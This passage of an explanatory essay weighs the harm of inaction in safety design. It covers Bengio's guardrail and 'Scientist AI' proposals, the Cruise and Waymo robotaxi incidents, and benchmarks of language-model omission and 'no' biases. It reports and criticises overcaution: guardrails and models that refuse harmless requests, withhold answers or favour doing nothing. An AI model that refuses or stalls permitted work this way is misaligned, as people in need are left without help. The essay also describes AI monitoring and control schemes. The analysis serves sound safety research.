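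### Three repairs

One fix is to apply the same bound to doing nothing. Both options then fail the 1 per cent test, so the designer needs a further rule for when every option fails. The natural rule is to choose the option whose bound is lower, so the robot gives the antibiotic.

This needs a good model of what happens if the robot does nothing, and it still fails if one theory predicts unusually bad outcomes from acting. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the man is allergic, and α is low enough for the allergy to count as plausible.

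| Theory | Probability | Harm if treated | Harm if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allergic | 95% | 2% | 10% |
| Allergic | 5% | 30% | 10% |

The bound is 30 per cent for treating him and 10 per cent for leaving him, so the robot leaves him. On average, treating him carries a risk of only 3.4 per cent. The rule has become worst-case planning, which does not account for how likely the worst case is.

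Another fix is to compare the two risks within each theory and block an action only if it raises the risk by more than some amount. In the original example, the antibiotic lowers the risk by 8 points, so the guardrail allows it. In the version with the allergy, it raises the risk by 20 points under one plausible theory. That is enough for the guardrail to block it, despite the benefit under the other theory.

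The designer could apply this test to inaction too. Leaving the man untreated raises his risk by 8 points if he isn't allergic, so both options fail again. The designer could instead choose the option with the smaller maximum increase, which is minimax regret applied to the risk of harm. That still leaves the man untreated, since 8 is less than treatment's 20. Using the average difference would favour treatment by 6.6 points, but the designer would lose the guarantee, which comes from using the most pessimistic plausible theory.

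The result of comparing differences also depends on how bad things already are. If the man had a 90 per cent chance of serious harm without help, a treatment with a 90 per cent risk would pass the guardrail. As with impact penalties, that is less reasonable if he is in danger because the robot neglected him all week.

The designer could instead prepare a fallback. Suppose the robot also stocks an older antibiotic that the man has taken before, with a risk of 0.5 per cent. When the guardrail blocks the new drug, the robot gives him the old one. This is the best of the three repairs when it is available, because he gets treatment and the risk stays below the threshold. But someone must have foreseen the infection, stocked the drug and judged its risk correctly. If the guardrail also checks the fallback, it may block it and the robot does nothing again, but if the fallback is exempt, a mistake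 about its safety goes unchecked.

### Where a refusal is cheap

The strongest defence of the guardrail is that people don't have to use it where inaction is dangerous, such as in treating a sick man. An AI system that proposes experiments or designs new materials can wait while people review a blocked proposal, and usually little is lost if they never approve it. Even if the guardrail would keep a system from landing a burning aircraft, the system could still do much valuable research, and people could use it to design better systems for emergencies.

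In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build this condition into a later version of the guardrail, which decides whether to release an AI system's predictions. They assume that withholding a prediction is the conservative option and leads to inaction. Where abstaining carries its own risk, they say, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a guardrail for actions needs a conservative default.

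This seems right for a research assistant whose proposals people review anyway, because the objection about inaction has little force there. But it is hard to limit the guardrail to such uses. For example, a hospital might come to rely on the assistant to flag dangerous drug combinations, and a withheld answer could then hurt a patient.

Even in a suitable setting, a developer whose guardrail blocks most useful work may raise C or α until the system becomes productive, without any new evidence that the actions are safe. A designer might lower the weight on an impact penalty in much the same way.

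Some wrongful refusals may also be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) examines guards that check a language model's text against a policy. It proves that if the model can produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs violate the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but the paper points out that a guardrail that stopped every unsafe output could still create risk because of what else it blocks.

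### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes the guardrail in a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. It could help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments, and check the actions of other AI systems.

As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. Considering several interpretations could help it catch harmful inaction, since "do not let the patient come to harm" plausibly forbids leaving him untreated. But it could catch this only if it also checked the option of doing nothing.

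The proposal is more specific than the 2024 paper about what happens after the guardrail rejects an action. A simpler AI with narrower limits might take over, the guardrail might indicate the safest option, or the system might defer to a human. These fallbacks are sensible when there is time to use them. But one of the proposal's example uses for the guardrail is checking a self-driving car's steering decisions. If the guardrail rejects a steering command on a bend, something else has to steer the car immediately.

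The 2026 paper develops the part of the system that makes predictions. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write and doesn't simply imitate them. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor has no incentive to manipulate anyone, and they bound the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

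P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that the share is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. They say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly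 in practice.

The new guardrail uses the predictor's overall estimate instead of searching for the most pessimistic plausible theory, and its threshold is set low enough to allow for error. It compares releasing an answer with withholding it by taking the difference in the log-odds of harm, where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. For the antibiotic, the log-odds of harm are about −2.2 without the drug and −3.9 with it, or −3.3 if we include the possible allergy. The drug passes in both versions, which is an improvement on the 2024 rule.

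Log-odds work well for rare disasters but less well for people already in danger. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million. It would allow an answer that raised a patient's risk from 50 to 60 per cent. Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds, a risk of 0.1 per cent would grow to about 13 per cent. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and their safety case requires a separate check or assumption that the series of answers stays within an overall limit.

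That overall limit is also measured against a system that withholds every answer. If somebody in a crisis writes to the chatbot and gets no reply, any harm that follows is part of the baseline, as it is with an impact penalty measured from inaction. The theorem can therefore show that the predictor is unlikely to add much harm by answering, but it does not cover harm from refusing to answer.

The safety case has not yet been tested empirically. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio leads the research, describes it as a formal argument based on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. The argument does not cover isolated honest mistakes, misuse, or larger systems that use the predictor to act. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources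 for training and evaluating the main components.

According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models. People already use those models for many purposes, so for each use the developers would have to work out what is lost when the guardrail blocks an action and what should happen next.

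## Two robotaxi incidents: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

Robotaxis already use fallbacks on public streets. Neither company's cars are known to have reasoned over a reward posterior, but the two incidents test an engineering form of the same assumption, that a vehicle in doubt always has something safe to do. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco moved when it should have stayed still, and in December 2025 many Waymo cars in the same city made the opposite error.

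### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not finish its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that the name is misleading. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the definition requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest available, and J3016 states that it is not a safety standard.

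The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for several years that the definition needs a minimum standard. Under J3016, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own, while a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not. On this view, stopping counts as a fallback only if the vehicle stops somewhere reasonable.

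### Cruise: a fallback chosen from a wrong picture

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, so the car kept accelerating. She did leave its lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

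Koopman reconstructed what followed from an external investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only now and then |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead, where immediate braking would still have avoided her |
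| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, describes how the software chose its response after a collision. A collision detection subsystem assessed who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The software could choose the wrong response if the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

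Cruise says the Nissan threw the woman onto the ground in the robotaxi's path, while Koopman says she was at least partly on the robotaxi's bonnet before it ran her over. Both say the software mistook the impact for a side collision. The software relied on what it had been tracking just before the collision, and the robotaxi's body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side collision, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. But it requires much more confidence than staying still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the lane causes 10 points of expected harm whether or not somebody is under the car. Pulling over causes 1 point if nobody is there and 1,000 if somebody is. If p is the probability that somebody is there, the expected harm from pulling over is 1 + 999p. This is less than 10 only if p is below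 about 0.9 per cent, so the car should move only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that nobody is underneath. A program that classifies the crash as a side collision and then looks up the matching response can't apply this test, because it has already discarded p.

There was plenty of evidence for a higher p. The software had tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, and then lost her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying them. One of the car's front wheels then spun because her body was holding the car back. The software treated the spin as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This second fallback limited the harm because it didn't depend on recognising a person.

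Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from a remote assistant before moving. Assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over, so a short wait would probably have been enough. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. He recommends accepting a brief obstruction after a collision, regardless of public pressure.

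The recall covered 950 copies of the driving system. Cruise had developed an update to the collision detection subsystem, and said the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had been running the update. The company had already paused its driverless fleet and planned to install the update before resuming. It estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is so rare that the fault is hard to find by test driving.

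Staying still would not have been harmless either, since the woman would have remained trapped under the car, but it was the better choice. When emergency crews arrived, they asked the remote assistants to keep the car in place while they freed her. The update therefore replaced one fallback with another for one kind of collision, which the car still has to recognise.

Koopman's account is limited because the investigators interviewed only available employees and contractors, and parts of their technical report are heavily redacted. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. Koopman attributes much of the damage Cruise suffered to its failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, which is a separate problem from the design of the fallback.

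### Waymo: waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo says in its account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply, and the resulting backlog left some cars standing in traffic.

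According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative at first declined to give the California Public Utilities Commission the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, in a January filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help.

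That total overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals, because it includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers and ordinary traffic. Waymo adds that without an expert review of each stop, it cannot be certain the help was always necessary. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it by hand. That makes about 60 retrievals, which matches the "more than 60" city officials reported, though some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

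The timing suggests that the system coped until demand passed a certain level. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, and answers slowed. Each car had instructions to wait for an answer. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor told Waymo's chief executive in a message that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its ride service about nine minutes later.

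It is less clear how much harm the stoppages did. In its filing, Waymo mentions two occasions on which emergency workers took over one of its cars and moved it. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that, at a city hearing in March, a deputy fire chief described a Waymo car encroaching on an emergency scene until a firefighter dealt with it. A supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

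### Why everyone asked at once

A company with enough assistants for ordinary days can have far too few for a blackout. In an invented fleet of 800 cars, each car normally requests help once every four hours, and an assistant needs about a minute to answer. The fleet then makes 200 requests an hour, which keeps 3.3 assistants busy on average. If the company employs ten assistants and the requests are independent of one another, only about one request in 400 has to wait.

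Now the power fails, and each car meets a signal it is unsure about once every 30 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would make 1,600 requests an hour, but the ten assistants can answer only 600. About 140 cars have stopped after ten minutes, and about 430 after an hour. The queue stops growing when 500 cars are waiting, because the 300 still driving then make exactly 600 requests an hour. Each stopped car then waits about 50 minutes for an answer.

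The company's records from ordinary days would not have revealed the problem. When cars run into difficulty independently, the total number of requests stays fairly steady, so a little spare capacity looks like plenty. A blackout makes every car unsure for the same reason, so their requests are correlated and many arrive at once.

The shortage of assistants in a blackout gets worse as the fleet grows. If the company had 8,000 cars, it would need only about 52 assistants to give the same prompt service on an ordinary day, because random peaks matter less in a larger fleet. But it would need at least 267 in a blackout that affected the whole fleet. It would therefore have about a fifth of the assistants it needed, compared with a little over a third for the smaller company. Waymo has said that it adopted its confirmation rules early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

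Sharing assistants between cities helps if the trouble is local. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for the company's entire fleet. If that many were working on 20 December and helped only cars in the blackout, each would have had at most about 12 cars to handle. However, the fleet had a little over 2,500 vehicles, so about a third of it passed through the affected area that day, which is a lot of correlated demand for a shared pool to absorb.

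The invented example also leaves out two things that would lengthen the delays. Stationary cars cause congestion, which puts other cars in situations where their software is uncertain. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking others, as Smith points out, so assistants may have to free the cars in a particular order. A system that handles each request separately could direct a car to move while another car is blocking it.

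Accounts differ on whether a queue fully explains the delays. Waymo attributes them to the number of requests, whereas CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Either way, the blackout was the common cause, because it created the need for help and, if the network did fail, also cut off the means of getting it.

### The freezing robot problem

A machine can also stop when it has nobody to ask, because its planner finds no safe way forward. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem. In a complex enough crowd, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

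The cause is how the planner makes predictions. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots among people before 2010 had the robot first forecast where each person would go and then look for a path through the gaps. The forecasts became less certain the further ahead the robot looked, until people's possible positions covered the whole floor.

Many researchers have tried to stop robots from freezing by improving their forecasts of how people will move. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot would still freeze even with perfect predictions. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor two metres wide. Together they take up 1.4 metres, and the robot needs 0.8. A planner that treats their paths as fixed finds a gap of 0.6 metres and stops. In practice, each person would move over by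 ten centimetres, and the robot would fit. The planner ignores how people respond to the robot, so adding more people to the same space can only reduce the room it finds.

Trautman's alternative predicts everybody's path together, including the robot's. It starts with a separate prediction for each, then multiplies in a factor for every pair at every moment:

P(all paths) ∝ Π P(pathᵢ) × Π (1 − α exp(−d²/2h²))

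Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much space they keep, and α is slightly below 1. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two collide, about 0.4 if they pass at a distance h, and almost 1 if they are 3h apart. This makes sets of paths that contain a collision very improbable and raises the probability of sets in which everybody gives way a little. The robot finds the most probable set, takes the first step of its own path and then repeats the calculation. If a person does not give way, the new observations outweigh the expectation that they would, and the robot goes around them.

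Trautman first tested two planners on recordings of a busy pavement in Zurich, giving each the start and goal of a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. Over ten runs, the joint planner's path averaged about 370 pixels in the video, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that predicted people separately. The people in a recording can't respond to a robot, but they had made room for the pedestrian. The test therefore showed only that the joint planner, unlike the other, predicted that people would make room.

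Trautman then sent a robot six metres across a university cafeteria at lunchtime. He counted a run as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of a person or a wall and seemed about to collide.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts people separately, with several possible destinations each | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts joint avoidance, with one destination each | 89 | 28% |
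| Predicts joint avoidance, with several possible destinations each | 108 | 19% |

The planner in the first row modelled each person in more detail than the one in the second but still did much worse, which suggests that modelling mutual avoidance mattered more. Its caution also made it dangerous, because the robot avoided the crowd by creeping along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. When the robot went through the middle, people made room for it.

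The results have limits. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, all three planners usually failed, and human operators driving the robot by remote control did better at every density. Trautman himself decided when a run had become unsafe. Overhead cameras tracked the people, so the robot didn't have to rely on its own sensors. *Frozone* (2020) criticises several later attempts for using fixed cameras or simulations and not fully dealing with what a moving robot fails to see.

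Trautman warns that a robot becomes aggressive if it assumes everyone will get out of its way. His robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second and could stop almost at once if a person did not yield. A car at 20 mph moves about 30 times as fast, so it should be much more cautious about testing whether a pedestrian will step aside.

### When stopping is the right choice

Stopping is often the safest thing a vehicle can do. A stationary car can't run anybody over, and an unnecessary stop is usually easy to correct, because the car can drive on a minute later. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, and Trautman stopped his own robot whenever a collision seemed imminent. Even at a dark junction, a short wait for a second opinion may be worthwhile.

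Whether a robotaxi should ask for confirmation depends on how soon the answer comes, as with the home-care robot and the nurse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking prevents one serious crash in every 100,000 requests, and that such a crash is as bad as 600,000 minutes of a car standing at a junction. Each request then justifies a wait of up to six minutes. If an assistant answers within ten seconds, asking is clearly right. If the queue is 50 minutes long, asking does more harm than good, although the junction is equally dangerous in both cases. The justified wait is even shorter if the car is blocking a fire engine.

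The rule each Waymo car followed could therefore be reasonable for one car on an ordinary evening but harmful for hundreds of cars in a blackout. Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car, but many stopped cars block each other and everyone else. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman calls the episode an "operational management failure" in handling so many requests at once. Testing a fallback on one vehicle at a time would not reveal this fault.

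Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks less human intervention would make the cars safer. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that regulators had created the problem by requiring one. He may be right about dark traffic lights, which the cars mostly handled by themselves. The Cruise case is evidence against making this a general rule, because the Cruise car acted without waiting for a person and made a bad injury worse.

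In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, says the federal government should instead make companies keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. This would shorten the queue, but in the invented example the company would need nearly three times its normal staff, available within minutes. Extra staff would not help if the network had failed.

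### What Waymo changed

Waymo's own remedy reduces the number of requests. By the end of January, it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. It had also added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and makes them less likely to send requests. At the hearing in March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company can now tell the fleet directly about a regional outage, so the cars need not contact an assistant at each dark light.

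This works well for correlated requests, because one message can resolve the doubt for hundreds of cars that are unsure for the same reason, and the size of the fleet no longer matters much. But staff have to recognise the event and have an instruction ready for it. The company has also replaced many separate judgements with one, so a mistaken instruction would reach every car in the region at once.

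The change is also specific to blackouts. An earthquake could bring down buildings, close roads and cut the network, and a single message about traffic lights would not be enough to guide the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could then block emergency crews. Koopman told Cyprus Mail that after the blackout, regulators should require some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and vehicles blocking roads.

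The California DMV and Public Utilities Commission both said they were looking into the outage, and the DMV said it was also drafting standards for remote drivers. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules in the current proceeding. The city disagreed, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state in July 2026 for new standards covering major events and emergencies, after Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. A message about dark signals might not help on a night when the signals work and crowds fill the streets.

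In November, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, not to the blackout. Pulling over is harder in a freeway construction zone than on a city street because roadworks can remove the shoulder, and a car that stops in a live lane has fast traffic behind it.

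## Language models that favour inaction

Language models can lean towards inaction without anyone having planned it, whereas a robotaxi that stops in traffic is usually following a fallback that its designers wrote. The models may refuse a harmless request, abandon a task or advise a user to leave things alone. Researchers measure these behaviours with different tests, several of which give a perfect safety score to a model that does nothing.

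### Inaction or the word "no"?

For the first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to 285 Americans and four language models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The dilemmas included whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Dolan (2025) describes the study in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

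A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to check whether logically equivalent versions received the same answer. A third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The models showed omission bias in both studies, and they also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the tendency to answer "no" with the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call.

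The two habits are easy to confuse. Suppose a driver has hit a deer, which is lying badly injured in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. The table shows how three respondents would answer four questions.

| Question | Wants the deer's suffering ended | Prefers not to intervene | Prefers the word "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting. Will you tell him to do it? | Yes | No | No |
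| The friend is waiting. Will you leave him waiting? | No | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to do it. Will you stop him? | No | No | No |
| The friend is about to do it. Will you let him go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the second and fourth questions distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

### The OMIT benchmark

The deer example comes from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which criticises the earlier work as too narrow. The paper objects that this work used only 13 paired dilemmas and a few families of models, took its scenarios from studies of people, concentrated on conflicts between utilitarian and duty-based ethics, and tested no remedy. The objection about scenarios applies less well to the third study, which took its dilemmas from Reddit.

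Lee and colleagues started from 680 morally ambiguous scenarios in an existing collection and had a language model rewrite each in two versions, one in which the outcome happens only if the decision-maker starts it and one in which it happens unless the decision-maker stops it. In one scenario, the decision-maker owes money to a relative and has either not begun the repayment or has already scheduled a bank transfer for the next morning. If someone answers "no" to both "Will you initiate the repayment?" and "Will you cancel the transfer?", the relative gets the money only in the version where the transfer was already scheduled.

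The researchers then had a model answer every scenario in the role of five moral philosophers. They kept a scenario only if at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite, which left 218. They tested eight models on these and later added five more. For ten of the 13 models, the table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model did nothing in both versions, intervened in both, or chose the same outcome each time.

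| Model | Inaction in both | Intervention in both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
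| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

In all three families where the researchers compared sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o intervened in both versions more often than they did nothing in both. GPT-4o's strong preference for inaction in the 2025 study did not carry over to these scenarios.

The rates also depend on how the researchers chose the scenarios. Averaged over the original eight models, omission bias was about 30 per cent on the selected scenarios, 17 per cent on a random sample of all the usable ones and 12 per cent on a sample of those left out. The benchmark is therefore good at finding the bias but overstates how common it would be in an ordinary set of dilemmas. It had no human participants, so it cannot confirm that the bias is stronger in models than in people.

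A more basic problem is that the benchmark includes only the first and third questions in the deer table. In both, "no" means inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question gets the same score as one that avoids intervening.

### How strong is the pull towards "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. He had expected them to agree too readily, as people do in surveys.

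Braun's figures support a different reading: the models seem to have leaned towards rejecting the statement they were given, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no". When GPT-4o chose between two neutral labels, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the first 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. Asked whether it disagreed with the first label, it said "no" 1,476 times. Braun compares this with the 1,265 times it picked the second label, and finds an increase. But a "no" to that question endorses the first label, so a consistent model would have said it 2,129 times. By that comparison, all five models said "no" too rarely when asked whether they disagreed, and too often when asked whether they agreed.

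*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences by varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels independently. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, for a total of 1.35 million trials. It measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1.

With its extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed first, so it said "no" both to approving of a course of action and to opposing it at least 91 per cent of the time. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this score and its position as the second option for −0.21. The model had no clear tendency to reject the proposal itself. By contrast, Luna, a version of GPT-5.6, had a yes-no score close to zero but favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42 when it answered with neutral labels.

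Some of the omission bias that Lee and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore be a habit of saying "no". If so, the habit is weaker here, because the model said "no" to both questions in only 18 per cent of their scenarios. How much the word matters evidently depends on the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement.

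A better measurement would let the model answer in its own words. Huang tried this and had other models record which course each answer recommended. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers they both scored, and the results were close to those from numerical ratings. Using this method on paired scenarios like the deer could show how much omission bias remains when the model isn't given "no" as an option.

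### Where the bias comes from and what reduces it

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. Neither the original model, trained only to predict text, nor a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what its developer and users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This is plausible, since a person rating one answer at a time never sees that the model gave the opposite advice when somebody reversed the question. But the study compared versions from only one family of models, and it doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning caused the biases.

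Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt.

| Prompt | Inaction in both | Intervention in both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, then argue the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, then imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

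Thinking step by step cut omission bias by 16 points, but only half of that reduction came from answers becoming consistent. The other half came from models choosing intervention in both versions, which is equally inconsistent. Stating a principle first raised Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent. The two prompts that asked for a tentative answer before any reflection increased the average bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models first chose inaction because they were unsure and then found reasons for it.

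In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that warnings can backfire. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on several families of bias. One family included status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement because it is the present one. This bias usually favours inaction, but if the friend is about to kill the deer, keeping the deer alive requires intervention.

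A prompt meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 per cent in the family of biases that includes favouring inaction, although a similar prompt greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick whichever option came first. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity during use, which reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent overall. For Qwen, the adjustment against this family of biases also lowered performance on other tasks by up to 19 points. The family draws on the tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) developed for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. It also includes anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates, so these results provide little evidence about inaction specifically.

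Whether developers should remove the bias entirely is also debatable. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people often rely on biases successfully, so the decision to keep one should depend on how well it works in the world. Someone who thinks it wrong to overrule other people's decisions might reasonably leave the friend alone in both deer scenarios. That defence doesn't apply to the debt case, where the debtor made both decisions. Maier adds that the studies measured the advice models give, not whether anybody follows it.

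### Agents that can quit

A model that advises doing nothing leaves the decision to the user, but an agent that operates software can stop the work itself. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether permission to quit makes such agents safer in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They used ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates the tools and their results. Its 144 tasks involve 36 sets of tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator is meant to create situations in which the agent will make a mistake.

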